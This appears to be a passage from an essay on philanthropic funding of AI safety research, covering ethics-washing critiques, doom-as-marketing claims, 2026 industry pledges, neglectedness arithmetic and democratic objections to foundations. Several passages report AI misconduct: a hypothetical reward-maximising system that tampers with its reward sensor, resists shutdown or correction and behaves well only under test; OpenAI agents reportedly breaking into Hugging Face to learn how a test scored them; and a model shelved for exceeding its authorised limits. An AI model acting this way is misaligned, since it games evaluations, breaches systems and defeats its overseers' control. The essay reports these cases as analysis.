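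People inside the field were using the word "legitimating" by December 2018, a year before the public read it. The evidence is better than for most versions of the charge, because it includes a specific law and messages written at the time. But it comes from one participant, and Ito did not answer requests for comment. The Partnership's final statement acknowledged that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone. Ochigame thought this was an easy concession, because none of the Partnership's big companies sold software that produced such scores. Talk of ethics also did not always prevent legislation, since some cities banned facial recognition.

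In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint. He used the term "ethics washing" for companies funding academic research to create the illusion of action and stall real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

Both men were criticising company money for AI ethics, and neither argument applies easily to FLI's grants. FLI's winners mostly worked in universities and had no company projects to endorse. The argument fits OpenAI better, because it both employed safety researchers and built the systems they worried about. It also fits some of the funding for research on present harms. Ito had financed many projects through the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. (Pierre Omidyar, one of the fund's two largest backers, also funds The Intercept, as the article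 disclosed.) A company can use research on bias to make its product fairer and easier to sell, which would be much harder to do with research on whether the product might kill everyone.

### Doom as advertising

The claim that fear sells AI became common in 2023, after the success of chatbots. That spring, Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* compared warnings of doom to the familiar sales technique of frightening people and then selling them the solution. It also suggested that the resulting rules would hand AI to a few supposedly trustworthy companies. This could reconcile Atkinson's complaint with the critics', because frightened legislators might regulate AI in a way that protects the largest firms from competition.

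Ryan Calo developed the argument in Undark after company leaders signed the statement on extinction that May. He thought warning about a hypothetical threat cost companies far less than dealing with bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague papers, workshops and "donations to computer science labs" whose members used the right language. He added that "doomsaying is great marketing", because people who believe AI could end humanity will also believe they can't do without it.

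Calo believed most of the signatories were sincere, and his argument is mainly about who stood to gain. He did not identify a customer who had bought AI because of a warning, or a rule that legislators had dropped. His best evidence was that Sam Altman signed the statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome. Someone who wanted to look trustworthy without being constrained would likely endorse a vague global priority and resist a specific law, but a sincere person could do the same if they thought the European rules were bad.

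The marketing theory fits 2015 poorly. OpenAI had nothing to sell at its launch, and Musk's warnings drew attention to work at companies he did not own. FLI's later conduct also counts against the theory, since the open letter that Techdirt was criticising was FLI's call for laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. Because Musk was buying thousands of processors for his own AI project, one Techdirt reader suspected that he wanted competitors to slow down while he caught up. That suspicion also fits his 2017 speech, but hampering the rest of the industry is nearly the opposite of legitimising it.

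### Promises and a shelved model in 2026

In September 2026 the leading companies gave both sides of the argument new material. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

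Evaluators inside a company could be a much stronger check than the academics in the Partnership on AI, who could only object. That depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings and the company has to act on them. Until those conditions are met, the commitment is only a promise, though it improves the companies' reputations immediately.

OpenAI's next decision was more expensive. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that the company had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A company that shelves its newest product gives up sales and gives competitors time to catch up. If OpenAI's safety work existed only for show, we would expect the company to have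 ignored the test results.

Self-interest may explain part of the decision. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and a similar incident involving a product in public use could have led to lawsuits and new laws. But companies often take safety seriously because accidents are expensive, and the public still benefits. The greater weakness is that OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway. Its conversion from a charity's laboratory to a business had already shown how much its commitments could change when it needed money.

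The next day, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Critics wanted a law instead. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called self-regulation "very important" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

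It is much less certain that the accord prevented a law. Trump was already hostile to regulation, so there might have been no federal law even without it. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering doing so. The accord will look like an early step towards regulation if Congress makes independent audits compulsory, but critics will have the evidence they lacked in 2016 if a bill fails because its opponents can point to the accord.

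The connection with the original donors is indirect. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, half of the companies that signed, came wholly or partly from the group that Musk and the others assembled in 2015, though the grants for safety research had little to do with that. Musk, who signed for xAI, had told the governors nine years earlier that no company could pause without losing out to competitors that kept going, which is still a good reason to doubt that a voluntary accord will be enough.

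## Should private donors decide which neglected research gets done?

Private donors had a good case for starting research on long-term AI safety in 2015, when companies had little reason to pay for it and governments had barely considered it. The case requires guesses about whether early research would help, though it doesn't require multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives. A handful of people made those guesses on everybody's behalf, and political theorists object that such power is undemocratic and that taxpayers subsidise it. Their objection is fairly weak against grants to professors who study software, and stronger against money that affects laws, public research programmes or the control of a leading laboratory.

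### Why companies and governments left a gap

A public good is something that everybody can use if anybody can, and that costs no more when more people use it. In an essay for Boston Review, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, gives the examples of a well-lit harbour and clean air. A shipowner who refuses to pay for the harbour lights can still steer by them, so a business that needs paying customers will provide too little light.

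Companies also spend too little on safety research that will be published, because each receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that a $1 million study would save 20 AI companies a total of $10 million in accidents, spread evenly among them. Each company would gain $500,000, so none would pay for the study alone, although it is worth ten times its cost. The problem is more extreme for research that protects against extinction, because almost all the benefit goes to people who own no shares in an AI company and buy nothing from one. The 20 companies would spend too little on it even if they acted together.

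Companies pay for some safety research, because a firm whose cars crash will lose customers. The case for donor funding is therefore weaker for a project like Percy Liang's, on systems that notice when their assumptions have failed, than for Ramana Kumar's, on an agent that rewrites its own program. Critics had most reason to dislike FLI's awards for work on superintelligence, but that work also most needed a donor.

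Governments usually pay for public goods out of taxes, but Reich explains why they may neglect some. Politicians tend to fund what most voters want, at a level that suits a voter in the middle of the political spectrum. In Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2018, he added that voters expect reliable results and dislike waste, so an official who pays for a risky experiment may lose the next election if it fails. An official who funded research on existential risk from AI in 2015 would have had trouble justifying it to voters. Protection from extinction also benefits people in every country. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if its government counted only its own citizens, it would ignore most of the benefit.

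None of this shows that governments can't fund speculative work. Reich himself points out that they pay for basic research with uncertain outcomes. A government may also decline to fund something because its officials have thought about it and disagree, which is not a failure to provide a public good. The Obama administration's science council thought that superintelligence should hardly affect current policy, but it still favoured research on AI's longer-term capabilities, so it had not rejected the kind of work that donors were paying for.

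### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra money could buy). In an August 2015 report, GiveWell applied these criteria to AI by asking what the problem was, what a donor could do about it and who else was working on it.

The report's case that the problem was important rested partly on a comparison between AI systems and bridges by Jacob Steinhardt, a scientific adviser. Because a bridge has few functions and its materials behave predictably, an engineer can show that it is safe. A very capable AI system would work in far more varied circumstances, and might learn so quickly that nobody could make it safe by trial and error. On neglectedness, the staff found that few people were working on the problem full-time and that hardly any of them were experts in machine learning.

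Tractability was the weak point, because the staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Other people might do the most important work later, once they understood the danger better, and make early efforts redundant. But the staff also noted that the danger might arrive sooner, that a research community takes years to build, and that some of the work would help address surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment anyway. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, the other main adviser, suggested problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as getting systems to recognise when their predictions might be badly wrong.

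Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy while it was still a project of GiveWell, made a fuller and more confident case in May 2016. He defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He estimated at least a 10% chance that somebody would develop it within 20 years, though he would defend only a figure of at least 1% with great confidence. He worried about both deliberate misuse and accidents, but did not think a catastrophic accident very likely overall.

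Karnofsky admitted that tractability had long been his biggest reservation, since work on a technology that might be a century away "could easily be futile". Conversations about specific technical problems had changed his mind. One such problem concerns a system that learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward. If it became capable enough, it might discover that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then prevent anyone from switching it off or correcting it. The system could look safe in every test and misbehave only when it had enough access to the world to carry out the plan. The problem Karnofsky had picked turned out to matter. Ten years later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test scored them, which was related behaviour, though less drastic.

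His reservations were also sensible. He feared that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, that publicity might provoke bad regulation, and that well-funded laboratories might end up doing all the useful work themselves. He had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. Fewer were strongly sceptical than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be sceptics declined, and most of those who did talk to him had not spent much time on the question, so their support was weak evidence.

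### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had himself been skeptical of the argument for years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls first hearing it in 2007. He could follow its logic, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, its main advocate. He assumed that the experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI. He argued that much of the institute's worry would disappear if people could build powerful AI tools before they built agents, and he thought this was the skeptics' objection.

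Karnofsky began to doubt his assumption after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid that discussing it would make them look unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He then expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead, the book attracted a lot of praise, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents against it. Reports from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that his assumption was wrong. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that "there simply is no mainstream academic or other field" with the relevant expertise.

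This account is impressive because he was abandoning a position he had defended in public. He also saw that he might be too late, since Musk's gift and the open letter suggested that others had been persuaded too and that the subject might no longer be neglected. He continued only after Open Philanthropy had examined FLI's competition closely and commissioned a survey of the field.

But he learned mainly that experts had not refuted the argument, which fell far short of showing that it was right. Many of them had never examined it. He also resolved to give more weight to arguments popular among effective altruists, which made the echo chamber he feared more likely. Since Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals "major weight" in its decisions, one man's change of mind could redirect tens of millions of dollars. In a public agency he would have had to persuade more people,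 which would probably have been slower and might have caught some errors.

### What an extra million dollars buys

The case for neglected causes rests on diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising problems, and later researchers are left with harder or less useful ones. Suppose two fields are equally important and a donor has $1 million to give. One field already receives $5 billion a year. The other receives $5 million, which is close to Farquhar's estimates of spending on long-term AI safety in 2015 and 2016.

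A common assumption is that every doubling of a field's budget achieves the same amount of good. What a field achieves then grows with the logarithm of its budget, and the ratio between the benefits of the two gifts is:

$$\frac{\ln(6/5)}{\ln(5001/5000)} \approx \frac{0.1823}{0.0002} \approx 912$$

So the donor does about 900 times as much good in the small field, almost entirely because of the assumption about returns. The table shows how the result changes if only that assumption changes.

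| Assumption about returns | Good done by $1 million in the small field, relative to the large one |
|---|---|
| Every doubling of the budget achieves the same amount | About 912 times |
| Achievement grows with the square root of the budget | About 30 times |
| Every dollar achieves the same amount | Equal |
| A field achieves nothing until it has $50 million a year | None |

The last row is plausible. A new field may lack trained people, shared methods or any way to tell good work from bad, and another million dollars might not fix that. Karnofsky reported finding few AI safety grants that were ready to make, and said he was limited more by senior staff time than by money. But FLI had turned away most of its applicants the year before, so at least some people were waiting for funds.

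The calculation should also include Andrew Ng's doubt that anybody could do productive work on the problem yet. If there were only one chance in a thousand that he was wrong, the neglected field's 912-fold advantage would shrink to about 0.9, and the donor would do slightly better to give to the crowded field. If there were one chance in ten, the advantage would still be about 90-fold. Neglectedness can therefore make up for a lot of doubt about tractability, but it doesn't justify funding hopeless work.

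### Tiny probabilities and 10^52 lives

Dylan Matthews attacked a much more extreme calculation in 2015. Bostrom had estimated that if people learn to travel between stars and to run human minds on computers, the future could contain 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and that somebody could reduce the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

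$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$$

That comes to 10^30 lives saved on average. (Bostrom's own figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10^20, but the difference doesn't matter to the dispute.)

Matthews objected that people who make such arguments invent their probabilities. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might reduce the risk by a tiny amount that still counts as saving countless lives, or by an amount so much smaller that it counts as saving practically none. He didn't believe anybody could tell the two cases apart.

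In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander answered that people can often tell, because some numbers are too small to believe. He read Matthews's smaller probability as 10^-66 and compared it with the chance of a series of unlikely events. He imagined that, within moments, a tornado carries off a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher then sees a newspaper reporting an exact tie between Trump and Sanders in the presidential election and the winning numbers for his second lottery jackpot in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10^-65, so anyone who believed Matthews's number would have to think these events ten times as likely as the donation making a difference.

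He was right that nobody should add zeroes until a calculation gives the answer they wanted, but his reply doesn't fix a problem with Bostrom's argument. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a donation that reduces the risk by 10^-17 and one that reduces it by 10^-30 both beat every ordinary charity, so the calculation can't help a donor reject a weak project. And if a grant increases the risk by 10^-17, the expected harm is astronomical. People who feared superintelligence were soon accusing OpenAI of increasing the risk. When nobody knows whether a project will help or hurt, multiplying by 10^52 makes the uncertainty more frightening but doesn't help a donor decide whether to fund it.

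Alexander also wrote that people who worried about AI neither depended on this argument nor used it much. But Karnofsky recalled, in Open Philanthropy's account, that most of the MIRI supporters he had met in earlier years relied mainly on the claim that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make MIRI the best charity. MIRI rejected such reasoning, and its circle had named it "Pascal's mugging", after a story about a mugger who promises a reward so vast that a person who simply multiplies it by its probability will hand over a wallet. Matthews was therefore criticising an argument that people did make, but it did not persuade the largest donor in the field. Karnofsky had rejected it publicly in 2012 and still rejected it when he began to fund the work.

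A donor can make the case without counting any future lives. Suppose that advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, that about 7 billion people are alive, and that a $100 million research programme would remove one-hundredth of the danger:

$$7 \times 10^{9} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 700{,}000$$

On average, the programme would save 700,000 people at about $143 each. None of these probabilities is tiny, and someone who cares only about people now living could accept the conclusion. But if the programme removed only a millionth of the danger, it would save 70 people on average, at about $1.4 million each, and the donor could probably do more good elsewhere.

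The defenders are therefore right that their argument doesn't depend on the danger being extremely unlikely. But the effect of a single grant may still be very small, and nobody had a good way to measure it. Other kinds of giving, such as to political campaigns and basic science, have the same problem and aren't foolish. Because of this problem, though, donors should look for evidence that a project is useful instead of relying on the size of the possible disaster.

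### The democratic objection

Even if donors judged all this correctly, a critic can ask why they got to decide, a question much older than AI. Reich (2018), in *Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving*, recalls that John D. Rockefeller tried and failed to get Congress to incorporate his foundation. Louis Brandeis, who soon joined the Supreme Court, called it "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

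Reich had already made the main argument of his 2018 book, *Just Giving*, in Boston Review in 2013. He argued that voters can remove a politician and customers can leave a company, but outsiders who dislike a foundation's grants have no similar power. Applicants rarely criticise a foundation because they want its money. The law also allows a foundation to last for ever and to follow its founder's wishes after the founder's death. In her 2015 book *No Such Thing as a Free Gift*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey made a related argument that the Gates Foundation had great influence over health and education but was accountable to very few people for it.

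The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings extended the objection to donors with good motives. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), she argues that a rich person's influence can be undemocratic even if it is public-spirited and never passes through a legislature. HistPhil's *Political Scientists and Philanthropy* (2017) had already linked her to this view, so the objection was available during the period, although these writers usually wrote about schools and poverty, not AI. HistPhil also describes the philosopher Chiara Cordelli's harsher view that justice requires the rich to give much of their wealth to disadvantaged people. On her view, donors wrong the poor by spending that money on anything else, which would seem to condemn both the $27 million fund for AI ethics and Musk's grants.

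Saunders-Hastings told the Prindle Institute that the democratic worry concerns only philanthropy that affects outcomes "where we think control should belong to people". Most citizens wouldn't expect to vote on whether a mathematician at Cambridge studies self-modifying programs. But they do have a claim to control their own laws, so it is much harder to defend a donor who pays for a Senate adviser, or for almost half of a National Science Foundation programme. The OpenAI grant is also hard to defend, because it bought a seat on the board of a company whose product might affect everybody.

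Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell project, was thinking about legislation from the start. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful at that time, and that he might support institutions to study when it would be advisable, even if they ended up "simply making the case against such things for the foreseeable future". He may have been right about regulation in 2016, but Saunders-Hastings's objection applies to any private fund that helps decide whether the public needs a law, whether the fund argues for or against it.

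Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, one of several defenses of philanthropy against this kind of criticism, replies to Reich that his idea of accountability is too formal. Nobody votes for federal judges, but public opinion still restrains them, and a foundation that wants a good reputation may face similar pressure. That is true of Open Philanthropy, which published its doubts and conflicts of interest though no law required it to, but such pressure is less likely to restrain a donor who doesn't mind criticism.

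*Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that elected governments chose to encourage giving. If voters' representatives decided that the benefits outweighed the costs, the decision may be unwise, but it isn't undemocratic. This is a good answer to the claim that donors have seized power, but it doesn't show that the rules on giving are fair, and Reich objects mostly to the rules.

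*Philanthropy for the Disenfranchised*, an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, offers a more ambitious defence, arguing that giving can complement democracy when it serves people whom the political system leaves out. People in other countries and people not yet born have no vote in American elections, and extinction would affect all of them, so funding research to prevent it might well qualify. But these people also have no say in what the donor does on their behalf.

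### The taxpayer's share of a $10 million gift

Taxpayers help to pay for many large gifts. An American donor can usually subtract a charitable gift from taxable income, so the government gives up the tax it would have collected on that money. In 2015 the top federal rate was 39.6%. For an imaginary donor who gave $10 million in cash and could deduct all of it at that rate, the subsidy would have been:

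$$\$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.396 = \$3{,}960{,}000$$

The donor's net cost would have been $6.04 million. The example leaves out state taxes and the legal limits on deductions, and it is not an estimate of what Musk or any other real donor paid.

A gift of shares could have cost the public more. If the donor had bought the shares for almost nothing, selling them would have incurred capital gains tax at 20%, or up to $2 million, which giving them away avoided. With that tax included, the public's share would have been nearly 60%. Reich repeats a story in which the financier George Soros ended an argument at his foundation by saying, "This is my money. We will do it my way." A junior employee, who did not last long there, replied that about half of it would otherwise have been in the Treasury.

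The subsidy also grows with the donor's income. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich compares two people who each gave $1,000 to a food bank in 2017. The middle-income donor saved $150 in tax, and the donor in the top bracket saved about $390. People who took the standard deduction saved nothing. Reich would replace this system with an equal tax credit, for example 25% of any gift, with the credit capped at $1,000 a year. The public would then contribute $1,000 to the $10 million gift instead of almost $4 million.

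That would be fairer, but it would do little to reduce the power of the very rich. Reich admits that they would outweigh everyone else even without any tax relief. A donor frightened enough of superintelligence might well have given the full $10 million without the tax relief.

### Reich's partial defence

Reich wants to keep foundations, and his reasons apply well to AI safety. One reason is that foundations can pay for public goods that only a minority values, so the government is not the sole judge of what is worth doing. He concedes that the result reflects the tastes of rich minorities in particular, but thinks this may be better than leaving the government to decide alone.

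He puts more weight on what he calls the discovery argument. Companies have to show investors results within months, and politicians have to show voters results within a few years. Foundations answer to neither group, which makes them suspect but also lets them support experiments that may fail or take decades to succeed. He admires the model of Andrew Carnegie, who paid for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that each town contributed a modest sum every year. People liked the libraries, and the towns eventually took over the whole cost.

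On this view, a foundation should be a "humble servant" of democratic government that tries out ideas for the public to adopt or reject. Research on long-term AI safety was uncertain, unpopular with many experts and unlikely to produce results before the next election, which is the sort of work Reich has in mind. By 2023 the National Science Foundation was paying for some of this research. As Reich complains, few large foundations meet his standard, because most avoid risk.

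Reich's argument fits this research less well in other ways. Carnegie's towns could see whether anyone borrowed the books, but it is hard to observe whether a paper has reduced the chance of extinction. Carnegie also handed over control, while Open Philanthropy was still sharing the cost with the NSF. And the argument does not support donors who run a laboratory that builds AI, because a reckless experiment there could harm people who had no chance to refuse it.

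### Would the remedies work?

Reich suggests that large foundations periodically ask independent experts to review their strategies, as academics review one another's work. These experts could have asked whether long-term AI safety was the right subject, which FLI's reviewers could not. A panel that included Ng, Kate Crawford and an economist might still have approved the money, but its reasons would have been more convincing than those of the donor's friends. The panel would also have needed the freedom to publish a negative verdict.

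Disclosure is easy and has already proved useful. American law requires foundations to publish little beyond a yearly tax form, and Reich reports that fewer than one in ten has a website. Open Philanthropy went much further, and most of the evidence about its conflicts of interest comes from its own website. But readers who learn of a conflict can't do anything about the grant, so disclosure works best when someone outside the foundation can act on it.

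More funders would help if they disagreed with each other. A researcher whom one donor rejected could try another, and no single person's change of mind would redirect the field. In 2015–2018, however, the two main donors shared advisers and reviewers, so their judgements were not independent. Reich proposes a minimum size for foundations, perhaps $10 million or $50 million, because small ones can't afford the staff to run serious experiments. That might improve decisions but leave fewer people to make them.

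He would also limit how long a foundation can last, possibly to a hundred years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) explains that John Stuart Mill argued for time limits in the nineteenth century because he thought the dead should not rule the living. A time limit would not have affected Musk's gift to FLI, which paid for grants lasting a few years. It is much more relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, which has an enormous stake in the company.

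Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, consider whether everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. Applied strictly to extinction, the principle would give every person on Earth a voice, which no grant committee could manage. A funder could adopt a modest version by reserving seats on its panels for people who study present harms, or for members of the public chosen by lot, and by explaining its reasons when it overruled them.

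Public money answers the democratic objection most completely, since voters can remove the people who spend it. But it has the drawbacks that made private money useful, and a government might spend it on making AI more powerful. Public agencies can also depend on private help. Donors should probably fund research first and let the public decide whether to continue it, as in Reich's story about the libraries.

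### Is the field still neglected?

Long-term AI safety receives far more money than it did when Musk made his gift. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had put $336 million into alignment research by September 2025, according to Loi and colleagues. Governments now fund it too. In July 2025 the British government announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund led by its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the state. The fund was worth about three times as much as FLI's first awards. Its partners included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a charity funded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, so the public programme still involved companies and technology fortunes.

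These sums are still very small compared with the industry's spending. Matthews put investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 alone at $650–700 billion. Open Philanthropy's $336 million, given over about ten years, is roughly one-twentieth of 1% of that. The comparison is rough, because data centres cost more than researchers and the $336 million excludes what AI companies themselves spend on safety. That omission matters more now than it did in 2016, when the laboratories employed very few safety researchers.

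For a donor, the size of the field matters more than its share of the industry. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research now receives $100 million a year. If every doubling of the budget still achieves the same amount, an extra $1 million does about one-eighteenth as much good as it did when the field had $5 million. Researchers may make up some of that loss because they can now test their ideas on very capable systems instead of imagined ones. But a donor can't simply repeat the argument of 2015. The best remaining case for private money is for work that companies and governments have reasons to avoid, such as independent checks on the companies' own claims. A donor who holds shares in those companies is badly placed to fund that work.
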